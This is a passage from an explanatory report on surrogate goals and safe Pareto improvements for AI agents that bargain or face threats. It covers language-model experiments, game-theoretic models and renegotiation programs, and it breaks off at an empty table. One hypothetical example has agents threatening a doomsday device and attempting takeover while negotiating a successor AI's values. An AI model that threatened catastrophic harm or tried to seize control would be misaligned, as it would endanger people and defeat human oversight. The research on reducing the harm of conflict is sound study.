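- **Fine-tuning.** The team took answers to default threats and trained the model to give the same answers to the matching surrogate threats. They also trained it on default threats, to keep those responses unchanged, and on refusing pointless ones. They used 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing.
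- **Three steps.** One query checks whether the text contains a threat to burn money. If it does, a second query rewrites it as the ordinary threat it replaces. A third query chooses the response without seeing the original threat or any mention of surrogate goals.
- **Three steps with fine-tuned translation.** This works in the same way, but the team trained a model for the rewriting step on 71 of the scenarios.

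The separation in the three-step method matters because a model that knows a threat is harmless may be less willing to give in. If the first two steps work perfectly, the third step can't treat the surrogate threat differently from the ordinary one.

### Measuring the match

For each scenario, let *p*ₛ be the probability that the modified model gives in to the surrogate threat, and *p*₀ the probability that the original model gives in to the default threat. The main measure is the average over scenarios of

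(*p*ₛ − *p*₀)².

A value of 0.001 corresponds to a difference of about three percentage points. The team estimated each probability from 20 samples per scenario. If a model gives in to each of the two threats exactly half the time, the squared difference between two sets of 20 samples will still average 0.025 by chance, which corresponds to a gap of about 16 percentage points. The team corrected for this by subtracting an estimate of the random variation. The corrected figure is right on average, but it can be negative.

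Fine-tuning produced the closest match, with the three-step method slightly behind. The simple prompt did much worse on every model. It also changed responses to default threats, which the other two methods left essentially unchanged. Fine-tuning and the three-step method generally did well on pointless threats, while the simple prompt was inconsistent. Models fine-tuned on their own answers did better overall than those fine-tuned on answers from the more powerful GPT-4.

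To look for side effects, the team wrote 1,216 further scenarios in which money might burn but nobody makes a threat. In 950 of them the burning would be an accident. In the other 266 somebody plans it, often as performance art. A model with a well-behaved surrogate goal should act as it did before. These are the approximate changes in how often the models acted to save the money:

| Method | Change in behaviour |
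|---|---|
| Three steps | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |
| Simple prompt, with reasoning before the answer | Just over 5% |
| Fine-tuning | About 9% |
| Simple prompt, without reasoning | More than 10% |

The team also ran standard tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on the scores. The simple prompt greatly lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores, mostly because the model refused more questions, but didn't affect GPT-4's. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, only the simple prompt lowered scores, and only for a few models. The team also asked the models whether they agreed with statements about topics such as seeking power or deferring to experts. The three-step method didn't change these answers, while the simple prompt changed a few and made GPT-4 refuse far more often. The team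 favours the three-step method overall because it had the fewest side effects.

The team did all its fine-tuning on GPT-3.5 in April 2024, so the results show that the idea is feasible but don't describe current models. GPT-3.5 was also a poor test of the three-step method because it refused to rewrite so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced results.

The experiments also simplify the problem. Every surrogate threat has an obvious harmful counterpart, and the model has only two responses to choose from. A real business might answer a threat of hostile advertising by preparing its own advertisements, but the equivalent response to burning money is unclear. More importantly, nobody in the experiments chose which threat to make. The results show that a model can respond to both threats in nearly the same way, but not that a threatener would choose the harmless one. The team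 suggests measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat. Forethought also wanted to know whether models would keep a surrogate goal when modifying themselves or designing successors, which these experiments didn't test.

### Whether threateners believe in the goal

Bob will threaten to make the sphere only if he believes Alice cares about it. This gives her a reason to advertise the goal, but also a reason to hide it once she has it, since people who don't know about it can't use it against her. She might also pretend to have the goal, hoping to attract threats she can safely ignore. Bob knows this, so he has reason to doubt her even when she is sincere.

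*Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* (Baumann, 2018) describes a deeper tension. People learn what others value largely by watching what they do. Alice shows every day that she wants to stay alive, but a good surrogate goal affects almost nothing she does, so Bob has little evidence that she has it. She could spend resources guarding against platinum spheres, but that would waste them from the point of view of her original goals.

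Even slight doubt can defeat the scheme in the ransom game. Suppose the threatener thinks there is a 10% chance that the surrogate goal is fake and the target will ignore a threat to burn money. It then expects the target to pay 67.5% of the time instead of 75%. Even if the threatener never had to burn anything, it would expect only 2.7 from the surrogate threat, less than the 2.75 it expects from threatening harm. If the chance of a fake goal is 5%, the surrogate threat becomes attractive when the threatener would burn only about a third of a unit, provided the target takes the threat just as seriously. DiGiovanni suggests compensating for imperfect credibility in this way, but in this game it works only when doubt is small.

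AI systems may be able to do better than Alice. Their developers could give them a surrogate goal from the start and make their goals transparent. A threatener might also simulate a system accurately and see how it responds. The three-step method could help too, because its code shows that the final decision doesn't depend on which threat the agent received. A threatener would still have to verify that the principal was running that code and that the models performed the first two steps reliably.

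If the threatener doesn't believe that the target has the surrogate goal, the target is no worse off than before, because it faces the original threat and responds as it always would have. This protection holds only if adopting the surrogate goal doesn't change how the target responds to default threats.

### Whether threateners still prefer to do harm

A threatener that believes the agent has the surrogate goal may still prefer the original threat. In the version that the language-model experiments tested, the agent cares equally about the surrogate and the real harm, so a threatener has no reason to switch to threatening the surrogate. The principal could have the agent give in slightly less often to threats of real harm, but this would change its behaviour towards threateners who hadn't heard of the surrogate goal or didn't understand it.

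The threatener may also know its own costs better than the target does. Suppose doing harm costs it only 0.5, but the target believes the cost is 1. Threatening harm then earns it 2.875, while threatening to burn 1 unit still earns 2.75, so it threatens harm. The target could deflect this threat by taking a threat to burn 0.4 just as seriously, which would earn the threatener 2.9. But that would also raise the expected gain of every threatener whose real cost is 1 from 2.75 to 2.9.

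Baumann regards this as a trade-off. If everyone knew everyone else's costs, a tiny concession would deflect every threat. With private information, a target must make a larger concession to deflect more threats, which makes it a more attractive victim. He began to model the problem in two papers from December 2019. *Surrogate goals and private information* covers hidden costs such as damage to the threatener's reputation. In *Surrogate goals under uncertainty*, both sides know how uncertain they are.

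No concession will deflect a threatener that would gain from carrying out the harm, like the one in the previous section that profits from a reputation for ruthlessness. A surrogate goal also cannot stop ordinary theft. A thief takes a wallet for its money, not because the owner will mind losing it, so no harmless target could replace the wallet.

### Whether threats become more common

A surrogate goal might attract threats from people who would never have threatened real harm. For example, Baumann notes that death threats are illegal, which may make threats to create a platinum sphere more appealing. Others might be unwilling to hurt anyone but willing to burn money.

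With the payoffs above, a threat of harm lowers the target's average payoff by 5, from 10 to 5, while a surrogate threat lowers it by 3. The target still gains from a surrogate goal as long as threats become less than two thirds more common. If the harm were 800 instead of 8, with the same chance of refusal, a threat of harm would lower the target's average payoff by 203, and surrogate threats would have to be almost 68 times as common before the target was worse off. Surrogate goals therefore look most useful against rare but catastrophic threats, and much less useful against frequent minor extortion. Each additional threat also gives the threatener an average ransom of 3.

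Baumann wants a surrogate goal to be threatener-neutral, making threats neither more nor less attractive. If it made threats less attractive, threateners could punish people for adopting it, and they would direct that punishment at the original goals. Neutrality is hard to maintain, because new mining technology could make platinum spheres cheap, or industrial demand could make them expensive. Baumann suggests choosing a surrogate for which the threatener's disincentives rise and fall with those of the original threat. Burning exactly as much money as the harm would have cost is an attempt to do this, but it leaves out the risk of arrest, damage to the threatener's reputation and any reluctance to hurt people.

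### What happens when both sides adapt

All of these calculations assume that the target continues to pay as often as before. Its principal has a reason to change that:

| Chance that the target pays | Threatener expects | Target expects if the threat is to do harm | Target expects if the threat is to burn money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 2.75 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 8 |
| 0 | −1 | 2 | 10 |

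The principal does better if its agent pays less often when faced with a threat to burn money, which is not true of a threat of harm. A principal that could secretly instruct its agent to refuse every surrogate threat would keep the full 10. But a threatener that expects this will return to threatening harm. If the principal has already told the agent to refuse everything, the result is then (−1, 2).

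Vojta Kovařík turned this into a formal objection in 2021. In his example, bandits may ambush a merchant's caravan. If they stay away, the caravan gets 9 and the bandits get 0. If they attack with real weapons, each side gets 3 if the caravan gives in and −2 if it resists. A surrogate goal lets the bandits attack with water guns instead, provided the caravan treats these like real guns. Against water guns, the caravan gets 4 by giving in and 9 by resisting.

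Kovařík's main step is to include the people who give the orders. The merchant decides how the caravans respond, and the bandits' leader decides whether to use water guns. With these payoffs, a merchant earns more by ordering every caravan to resist as soon as more than half of the bandits use water guns. What happens next depends on the setting:

- If many merchants and bandits copy whatever works best, water guns spread first and resistance follows. Bandits who can get 1 by farming then give up banditry.
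- If the bandits can visibly commit first, or the merchant can predict what they will do, they keep their real guns because these make the caravan give in. The payoffs are 3 each, as they were without surrogate goals.
- If the same parties meet indefinitely, the bandits can keep using water guns and the caravans can keep giving in, because the bandits would return to real guns if the merchant ordered resistance. But this is only one of many possible equilibria.

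Merchants would welcome the end of banditry, but Kovařík points out that the "bandits" might be rangers who demand payment for keeping monsters out of the forest. If the rangers leave, the caravan gets −1 instead of the original 3. So the benefit of harmless threats often disappears once both sides adapt, and the outcome can be better or worse than the original situation.

This can happen without deliberate cheating. Once conflict does less harm, principals may gradually come to favour agents that bargain harder, or principals with more aggressive agents may outcompete the rest. Kovařík expected surrogate goals to achieve roughly what people can already achieve with contracts and some openness about their intentions. He put the probability of this at 75%, which he called a wild guess. He still thought the idea worth studying, partly because AI systems may be better than people at making credible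 commitments.

One reader replied that the merchant should commit both to treating the two kinds of gun alike and to resisting only as often as it would if water guns weren't an option, and that bandits should refuse to switch to water guns otherwise. Kovařík agreed that this would work but didn't see how people could make such a commitment. Once surrogate goals are common, a world without them may be too different for anyone to say how often the merchant would have resisted in it.

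Oesterheld accepted that the problem is real. If he planned to have an AI system manage his resources in 20 years, and knew it would have a surrogate goal, he might train it differently until then. But he thought the problem was avoidable in some cases. An agent that modifies its own goals immediately will make all its later decisions with the surrogate goal in place, so it has no reason to become more reckless. Two people in a dispute could also each hire a lawyer under a contract that pays the lawyer according to the modified payoffs, as if the harmless threats were real. A client might then beg the lawyer never to give in, but the lawyer would lose money by complying. The client could still choose an unusually aggressive lawyer, although Oesterheld doubted that people could easily tell how aggressive a lawyer would be.

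## Safe Pareto improvements by joint agreement

A surrogate goal changes how one party's agent responds to threats. Two parties who both fear a costly breakdown can also agree in advance to settle their dispute in a less destructive way. But each will compare any agreement with what it expects to get without one, and their expectations may be incompatible.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) illustrates the problem with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, separated by a desert that contains oil. Each country can demand the desert or refrain, with or without raising an army. An armed country can invade an unarmed one, so both raise armies, and if both then demand the desert, they fight a devastating war. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission of experts, whose judgement it trusts more than its own, but even brilliant commissions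 may both decide to demand the desert.

The parliaments could sign a treaty that divides the desert. But each would want more from the treaty than it expects from its commission, and they may have no idea what the commissions will do. Any expectations they do have may conflict. Suppose the dispute is a game of Chicken in which the winner gets 5. If both sides expect to win, both will turn down anything less than 5, even if no outcome gives both of them 5. Each side also has a reason to claim that it expects to win, whatever it believes.

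The Prisoner's Dilemma is easier because everyone expects both players to defect and get 0, so an agreement that gives them 1 each is clearly an improvement.

### A guarantee that needs no forecast

Oesterheld and Conitzer propose replacing the game with one in which every outcome is at least as good for everyone as its counterpart in the original. The parliaments tell their commissions not to raise armies, and to treat a clash of demands as if it were a war. They could do this by paying the commissions as if a war had happened. Each instruction applies only if the other country gives the same one, since otherwise a country could send its army against an unarmed neighbour. The commissions now face the same strategic problem as before, so they should make the same demands. If both demand the desert, the commissions lose their bonuses but nobody fights.

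The resulting game is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) on the original. If Π(*G*) is the outcome that the agents would reach in game *G*, then *G*′ is an SPI on *G* if

*u*ᵢ(Π(*G*′)) ≥ *u*ᵢ(Π(*G*)) for every player *i*, with certainty.

Surrogate goals are a special case of SPIs. Nobody knows what Π(*G*) is, so proving that something is an SPI requires assumptions about how agents' play in one game relates to their play in another. Oesterheld and Conitzer make two such assumptions.

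They assume that agents never choose a strictly dominated action, meaning one that does worse than some other particular action whatever the other players do, and that deleting it doesn't change how the agents play. Deleting one action may make others dominated, and these can be deleted too.

They also assume that agents play games with the same structure in the same way. Two games have the same structure if their actions can be matched up so that each player's payoff *v* in one game becomes *mv* + *b* in the other, where *m* is positive. The numbers *m* and *b* can differ between players but not between outcomes. This rescales each player's payoffs, much like converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit, and doesn't change the game's equilibria.

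Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* that these assumptions support only two kinds of SPI. Once the dominated actions are removed, either every outcome of the new game is at least as good as every outcome of the old one, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, or the games have the same structure and each outcome of the new game is at least as good as its counterpart in the old one.

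### Chicken with Concede

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, show how the second kind works in a version of Chicken in which Column has an extra action:

| | Column dares | Column swerves | Column concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| Row swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Column always does better by swerving than by conceding, so it never concedes. But conceding produces a total payoff of 8, while no other outcome produces more than 6. The players can gain the extra 2 if Row compensates Column for conceding.

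They do this through a token game. Each player secretly writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers together. The words do nothing by themselves, but the players have bound themselves to act on each combination as follows:

| Row writes | Column writes | What they then do | New payoffs | Original payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | Swerve | Column concedes and Row pays it 3 | 5, 3 | 5, 1 |
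| Swerve | Dare | Column concedes and Row pays it 5 | 3, 5 | 1, 5 |
| Swerve | Swerve | Column concedes and Row pays it 4 | 4, 4 | 3, 3 |
| Dare | Dare | Both dare with probability 5/12; otherwise both swerve | −2, −2 on average | −9, −9 |

Every original payoff *v* has become 0.5*v* + 2.5. This halves both what a player can gain and what it can lose by daring, so daring is worthwhile at the same odds as before. In the equilibrium where the players randomise, each still dares one time in six, but each player's average payoff rises from 2.67 to 3.83. A player who was certain of winning 5 still gets 5, so Row and Column can both sign even if each is sure it would have won.

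The agreement reduces the harm from a crash but can't eliminate it. If both players wrote "dare" and got 4 each, neither would have much reason to write "swerve", and the game would no longer have the same structure. Suppose the conversion treats both players alike. A payoff of 5 mustn't fall, so 5*m* + *b* must be at least 5. The payoffs in the outcome (5, 1) can't total more than 8 after conversion, so 6*m* + 2*b* must be at most 8. Together these require *m* to be at least 0.5, which means that −9 can rise to at most −2.

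### Commitments that others can check

In the desert example, each country has to trust that the other's commission will treat a harmless clash as a war. This is hard to verify, especially when the people making the decisions have a stake in the result. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* looks for SPIs that rely only on commitments others can verify afterwards from the players' actions.

One such commitment is to give up an action, as in the disarmament games described earlier. Alice, a contract lawyer, is negotiating a contract with Bob, who isn't a lawyer. She benefits from hiding loopholes in it, so he insists on a simple contract, which is less useful to both of them. If she credibly promises not to use loopholes, he has no reason to insist, and he doesn't have to commit to anything himself. They still have to bargain over how much each demands, but in Sauerberg and Oesterheld's example,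 her promise raises both of their payoffs by exactly 1 in every outcome of that bargaining.

Token games are also possible without payments. For example, two countries might dispute a seaway opened by melting ice. If both announce their claims diplomatically, each gets 2. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both send their navies, each gets −10. Each could also claim parts of the seaway that clearly belong to the other, but these claims are dominated because they would cause international outrage. A token game can use such claims in lotteries to turn each payoff *v* into 0.6*v* + 2, so that each country gets −4 instead of −10 if both send their navies. The lotteries need randomness that both countries can observe, and they deliver these payoffs only on average. Sauerberg and Oesterheld note that a token game without lotteries would guarantee its payoffs exactly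 but allow fewer SPIs.

Players can sometimes prove what they would have done by default. For example, a player may be known to follow the advice of a forthcoming paper. The player can then commit to a different action for each piece of advice the paper might give. If all players can do this, they can replace each Pareto-inefficient outcome with a better one, so an SPI exists whenever the original game could have ended in such an outcome.

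Finding an SPI can be difficult. Deciding whether a game has one that works by giving up actions is NP-complete. Even checking one proposed set of actions is as hard as graph isomorphism (deciding whether two networks have the same shape), which also has no known efficient solution in general. If only one player can reveal its default, the search is NP-hard. By contrast, linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can find token games with lotteries efficiently, so they may be more practical for AI agents in unfamiliar situations.

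### Burning, paying and betting

Token games can't improve every game. An SPI has to leave the payoffs of a Pareto-optimal outcome unchanged, because no Pareto improvement on that outcome is available. If a two-player game has two Pareto-optimal outcomes with different payoffs that survive the deletion of dominated actions, the conversion has to leave two different payoffs unchanged for each player. The only straight-line conversion that does so changes nothing. Ordinary Chicken has three such outcomes, so a token game can't improve it.

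In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld give the players further abilities, such as destroying some of their own payoff ("burning utility"). Burning makes an SPI possible in two-player games with exactly one surviving Pareto-optimal outcome, provided that outcome is the best surviving one for at least one player and that player could also have got some other payoff. If a game has no SPI without burning, burning can help only one of the two players.

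Chicken with Concede shows why burning can be useful. If Row can't pay Column, the outcome (1, 5) can't be improved. It gives Row neither its best nor its worst payoff, so all of Row's payoffs have to stay the same. Column's payoff from a crash can still rise from −9 to −5. But a lottery that sometimes avoids the crash raises Row's payoff too, so Row has to burn some of it to stay at −9. If the lottery mixes the crash with (1, 5), for example, Row has to burn about 2.9.

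Payments between the players are more powerful. They allow an SPI whenever no surviving outcome has the highest total payoff available in the game. If some surviving outcomes do, there is still an SPI if one player gets the same payoff in all of those outcomes, this is that player's best or worst surviving payoff, and another surviving outcome gives the player a different payoff. For example, suppose Row gets 6 instead of 5 for winning an otherwise ordinary game of Chicken, in which a crash gives each player −9. An SPI can then raise Row's other payoffs, including its payoff from a crash, which rises from −9 to −6, but Column gains nothing. Row can't offer Column a fixed share of the gain, because Row would then be worse off whenever it won.

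Even with payments, there is no SPI for the Chicken game from the beginning of this report, in which a crash gives each driver 0 and the other outcomes each total 2. But the players can turn to an outside bettor. They play a token game and promise that, whatever its outcome, they will both actually swerve. They then pay each other so that each ends up with what the token outcome would have given it. If the token outcome is a crash, each gives its 1 to the bettor and is left with 0. The bettor buys this claim in advance, and the players share the price.

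If each player swerves half the time, they "crash" one time in four and the claim is worth 0.5 on average. If the bettor buys it at that price, each player gets 0.25 in advance, and their average combined payoff rises from 1.5 to 2, the highest possible. No cars collide in a "crash", but the players still pay as if they had. For the bettor, this is an ordinary gamble. Two groups of players could do without a bettor by swapping claims on each other's failures.

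The scheme requires that selling the claim doesn't affect how the players play. They must not have made other commitments beforehand, because they could use those to raise the price by making a crash more likely. The bettor must have no influence on the game, and the price must stay secret until the game ends, so that the players don't treat it as information about each other. If these conditions hold and the bettor thinks every surviving outcome is possible, an SPI exists in almost every game. The exceptions are games in which every surviving outcome has the same total payoff and no deleted outcome has a higher one.

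### How often SPIs exist

To compare these methods, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. They drew each payoff independently from the range 0 to 1.

| Method | Games with an SPI | Games with an SPI that benefits both players |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on a single outcome | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Giving representatives different goals | 6.4% | 6.4% |
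| Token game | 9.0% | 8.0% |
| Token game with burning | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 13.3% |

Payments raised the share of games with an SPI about fivefold and increased the average gain in total payoff from 0.05 to 0.15. But in 33% of all games, an SPI with payments could help only one player. The other player would lose nothing by agreeing, but might refuse in the hope of getting something in return.

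These percentages are weak evidence of how often SPIs would exist in real disputes, where payoffs aren't independent random numbers. In a territorial dispute, for example, one side's gain is usually the other's loss. The results depend on which actions count as irrational. When the researchers also deleted actions that do worse than some random mixture of others, the share of games with an SPI under payments rose to 51.6%.

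### What happens to bargaining strength

The Center on Long-Term Risk regards SPIs as a promising form of differential progress on commitment, partly because the parties don't have to agree on what is fair. Kokotajlo's two AI systems, which went to war over different standards of fairness, could each have kept its own standard and still agreed to make the war less destructive.

Another reason is that SPIs such as surrogate goals can leave each party's demands unchanged. Higher demands would make a clash more likely, and lower ones would make a party easier to exploit. A government that would never sign a treaty weakening its position might sign one that only reduces the harm if negotiations fail. Sauerberg's talk in the Cooperative AI Foundation's online seminar *Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) was subtitled "Cooperative Commitments without Compromise".

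But leaving bargaining strength unchanged also preserves an extorter's advantage. An SPI guarantees each party at least the outcome it would have had without the agreement, and that baseline includes any threats the other side would have made. If the threatener in the ransom game would have left the target alone, the target still gets at least 10. If the target would have paid, the SPI guarantees it only 6. Unlike an SPI, the law of duress allows a court to compare a deal with the victim's position before the threat.

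The ransom game illustrates the methods above. The threatener decides whether to bind itself to "harm if refused", while the target decides whether it would pay. The payoffs to the threatener and target, in that order, are (0, 10) if the threatener doesn't bind itself, (4, 6) if it does and the target pays, and (−1, 2) if it does and the target refuses. Payments between the two can't produce an SPI here. Peace and a paid ransom both give the highest total, 10, but divide it differently.

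With an outside bettor, an SPI is possible. If the token game ends in a refused threat, the threatener does no harm. Instead, the target pays the bettor 8 and the threatener pays the bettor 1. Suppose the threatener always binds itself and the target refuses a quarter of the time. The bettor's claim is then worth 2.25, which the players split equally:

| | Without the agreement | With the agreement | Without any threat |
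|---|---|---|---|
| Threatener's average payoff | 2.75 | 3.875 | 0 |
| Target's average payoff | 5 | 6.125 | 10 |

The agreement prevents all the physical harm and benefits both parties. It also makes extortion more profitable, and the target remains far worse off than if nobody had threatened it. SPIs therefore make carried-out threats less harmful without barring threats or making them unprofitable. They are better suited to disputes like the one over the desert, where both sides have a claim and neither wants a war, than to dealings with a criminal who could be stopped.

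### How safe the assumptions are

An analysis has to include commitments among the possible moves before it deletes dominated actions. In the ransom game, doing harm always lowers the threatener's payoff by 1, so anyone who deleted it as dominated would conclude that the target was safe and overlook what a commitment device can do. Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid this problem in their example by assuming that the commissions can't make further commitments.

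The assumption that agents play similar games alike is more demanding. It is natural for an agent that maximises its expected payoff, because converting all its payoffs by the same rule doesn't change which choice is best. But agents may also respond to the size of the stakes or the way the game is described. In Chicken with Concede, a crash at −2 may frighten the players less than one at −9. If both therefore dared half the time instead of one time in six, each would average 2.5 in the token game, less than the 2.67 it would have averaged in the original.

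In the language-model experiments with surrogate goals, how closely the models' responses to matching threats agreed depended heavily on the method, which gives some reason for caution. Two AI systems may not play a token game as they would play the original, even if the numbers match. Developers could test whether they do before relying on it, though tests on ordinary disputes may not predict how the systems would behave when a war is at stake.

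When they allow payments, Sauerberg and Oesterheld also assume that players can transfer any amount of payoff without loss. But countries can't always compensate each other for territory or lives with money, and an AI agent may have too small a budget to pay what a token game requires.

### Choosing between SPIs

The players also have to agree on which SPI to use, because Chicken with Concede has several. An agreement could add 1 to every payoff instead of converting each payoff *v* into 0.5*v* + 2.5. A player who expects to win would prefer adding 1, which makes winning worth 6 instead of 5, while a player who fears a crash would prefer the original conversion, which makes the payoff from a crash −2 instead of −8. Row might instead propose adding 2 to its own payoffs and leaving Column's unchanged, and Column could propose the reverse.

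So the disagreement about what would happen by default can become a disagreement about which SPI to adopt. If the players fail to agree, they play the original game and risk a crash. In the random games, payments raised the share of games in which the players' interests conflicted over which SPI to choose from 3.2% to 8.4%. When the players could only give their representatives different goals, the figure was 0.2%, partly because fewer SPIs existed.

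### Better than the default, but perhaps not best

Oesterheld has himself pointed out a gap in the justification for SPIs. The theory shows that an SPI is at least as good as letting representatives play the original game, but not that it is better than everything else a party could do. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) describe the reasoning as a form of dominance, which can rule out an inferior option without identifying the best one.

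Suppose Row believes Column will swerve once it sees that Row has bound itself to dare. Row then expects 5 from binding itself. In the token game, it gets 5 only if it wins, and otherwise 4, 3 or −2. Unless Row is sure of winning, it would rather bind itself than sign the agreement. If Column reasons the same way and both bind themselves at the same time, both get −9. The theory of SPIs gives neither a reason to stop, because it compares the token game only with the default, and each player expects to do better than the default by binding itself.

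Similarly, parties who can't predict anything about the other side have a good argument for preferring the SPI to the default, but none for preferring it to a completely different strategy, such as always daring. Any good reasons they have to trust their representatives must come from outside the theory.

One reply is that a party can first choose its preferred strategy and then look for an SPI on it. Row could decide to bargain harder and still agree to make a clash less damaging. But Column also has to agree, and it may refuse if it thinks the prospect of an agreement encouraged Row to bargain harder. As the Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges, an SPI can leave everyone better off than their original strategies would have, even if some of them don't want to take part. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies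 when agents would choose SPIs without a joint agreement, as part of the programs they each submit.

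## Renegotiation programs and the 2026 research agenda

A token game works only if both players jointly agree to it. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé looked for an SPI that doesn't require such an agreement. As in any program game, each player submits a program without consulting the other, and the improvement takes effect if both programs contain the right instructions.

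Their players also have definite beliefs about each other, which the parliaments in the desert dispute may lack. Each player assigns probabilities to the programs the other might submit and chooses the program with the highest expected payoff. If all players do this, the result is a subjective equilibrium, which can end in a clash because the beliefs can be wrong.

Their example is a meeting that two people's AI assistants have to arrange. It takes place only if both assistants choose the same time slot:

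| Choice | First person's payoff | Second person's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both choose slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both choose slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Different slots | 0 | 0 |

Suppose each assistant thinks the other will probably ask for its own favourite slot but give way to a program that never concedes. Each assistant's best response is then to use a program that never concedes. One insists on slot 1 and the other on slot 2, so no meeting takes place.

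### Playing the original strategy first

A renegotiation program contains the program that the player would otherwise have submitted, which is called its default. It works as follows:

1. Read the other player's program. If it isn't a renegotiation program, do whatever the default would do.
2. If it is, work out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. Look up what each side proposes in place of that outcome. A proposal must be at least as good for both players.
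4. If the proposals match, carry them out. If they don't, do what the defaults would have done.

If both assistants propose slot 3 in place of a clash, the two people meet then and each gets 1 instead of 0. Neither assistant has softened its original demand, and each would still insist on its favourite slot against an ordinary program.

For any pair of defaults, renegotiation leaves both players at least as well off as they would be without it. Players can therefore add renegotiation to whatever strategy they prefer, which partly closes the gap that Oesterheld found in the justification for safe Pareto improvements (SPIs).

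The proposal can still involve conflict. DiGiovanni gives an example in which two agents negotiate over the values of a successor AI. One demands a half share for its own values. The other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. Their renegotiation programs make the same demands, but when these clash, both propose that each side try to take over without using the device, which makes the conflict much less destructive.

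### Agreeing on what to propose

Matching proposals can be as hard to reach as matching demands. If assistant 1 proposes slot 1 in place of a clash and assistant 2 proposes slot 2, the clash remains.

The paper's second algorithm therefore has each program list all the outcomes it would accept. If the lists overlap, a fixed selection rule picks an outcome from the overlap that no other outcome there improves on for one player without hurting the other:

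| Assistant 1 accepts | Assistant 2 accepts | Result | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Clash | 0, 0 |
| Slot 1 or 3 | Slot 2 or 3 | Slot 3 | 1, 1 |
| Slot 1 or 3 | Any slot | Slot 1 | 3, 1 |

Here assistant 1 loses nothing by adding slot 3 to its list. The extra slot lets the meeting happen if assistant 2 won't accept slot 1, and makes no difference if it will.

When the players can also use lotteries, a longer list can leave a player worse off. Suppose the lists would otherwise overlap only at a lottery worth 1.5 to the first person and 0.5 to the second. If assistant 2 also accepts slot 3 and assistant 1 adds it, the rule might pick slot 3, giving the first person 1 instead of 1.5. So each program's list has to depend on the other's. A program first computes what renegotiation would otherwise lead to, then adds only outcomes that are at least as good for both sides as that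 result.

The program also limits how much these additions can give the other side. For each player *i*, the limit is the lowest payoff that the player gets in any Pareto-efficient outcome:

*m*ᵢ = min *u*ᵢ(*a*), over all Pareto-efficient outcomes *a*.

An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no other outcome is a Pareto improvement on it. In the meeting example, the efficient outcomes are slot 1, slot 2 and lotteries between them, so *m*ᵢ is 1 for each person, which is also what a person gets by giving way completely. The additions raise the other side's payoff to *m*ᵢ if it would otherwise be lower, and leave it unchanged if it is already higher.

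Neither player has a reason to hold out for a particular selection rule, because they can reach the same outcomes under another rule by changing their lists. They still have to agree on one rule, much as programs that compare each other's text have to use the same programming language.

### What each player can count on

The main theorem is that, under certain assumptions, a player never expects to lose by extending its list in this way. If the other program accepts none of the additions, nothing changes. If it accepts some of them, the outcome is at least as good for both players. Once both have extended their lists, each player *i* is certain to get at least *m*ᵢ, so neither ends up worse off than if it had fully conceded. Each player can therefore have its own reason to use such a program.

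However, the theorem doesn't show that a player expects to gain. To fill this gap, *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* also assumes that players who expect the same payoff either way choose the longer list.

A coin toss between slots 1 and 2 would give each person 2 on average, twice the guaranteed amount. But if assistant 1 added the coin toss to its list, an assistant 2 that would have accepted slot 1, for a payoff of 1, could remove slot 1 from its own list and get an average of 2. The first person would then get an average of 2 instead of 3. An assistant can avoid giving the other side this reason to hold out by offering it no more than it would get by conceding.

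Repeated renegotiation doesn't necessarily help. If each player expects the other to concede almost everything by the last round, each offers only a little in every round. Both gain each time, but they finish barely above the guarantee. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé prove that this can happen with any fixed number of rounds.

The guarantee is most valuable when conflict would be far worse than surrender. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton point out in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* that programs of this kind prevent total annihilation if two powers would each rather yield to any demand than face it.

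### What the theorem assumes

The players must commit independently of each other. A player either believes that its own choice of program gives almost no evidence about the other's choice, or ignores any such evidence, as a causal decision theorist would. The players must also know each other's payoffs and know that every commitment is fully credible. Macé and colleagues expect that the result can be extended to players with private information.

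Verification requires each program to recognise whether the other is a renegotiation program and work out how that program would have responded to different programs, which goes further than checking that a program will run. Real institutions only roughly approximate this, for example through climate bills that take effect if other countries pass similar ones.

The most disputed assumptions concern beliefs. Each player must be certain that the other won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate, for example by bargaining harder. The argument for this is that it would be pointless to punish a player for an offer that benefits both sides. Macé and colleagues originally called their assumptions about beliefs "mild", but since July 2026 they have described them as "arguably strong".

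The researcher Lukas Finnveden raised one reason for doubt, which DiGiovanni accepts. The second algorithm offers its fallback to any program that uses the same kind of renegotiation, however aggressively that program bargains. An opponent therefore risks little by bargaining more aggressively.

The ransom game, which isn't an example from the paper, can illustrate the danger. Its efficient outcomes are peace (0, 10), a paid ransom (4, 6) and lotteries between them, so the guaranteed payoffs are 0 for the threatener and 6 for the target. After a refused threat, the players could reach (0, 6) instead of (−1, 2) if the threatener left and the target destroyed 4 units of its own money. Each would then get what it would have got by giving in.

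| Chance that the target pays | Threatener expects without renegotiation | Target expects without renegotiation | Threatener expects with renegotiation | Target expects with renegotiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
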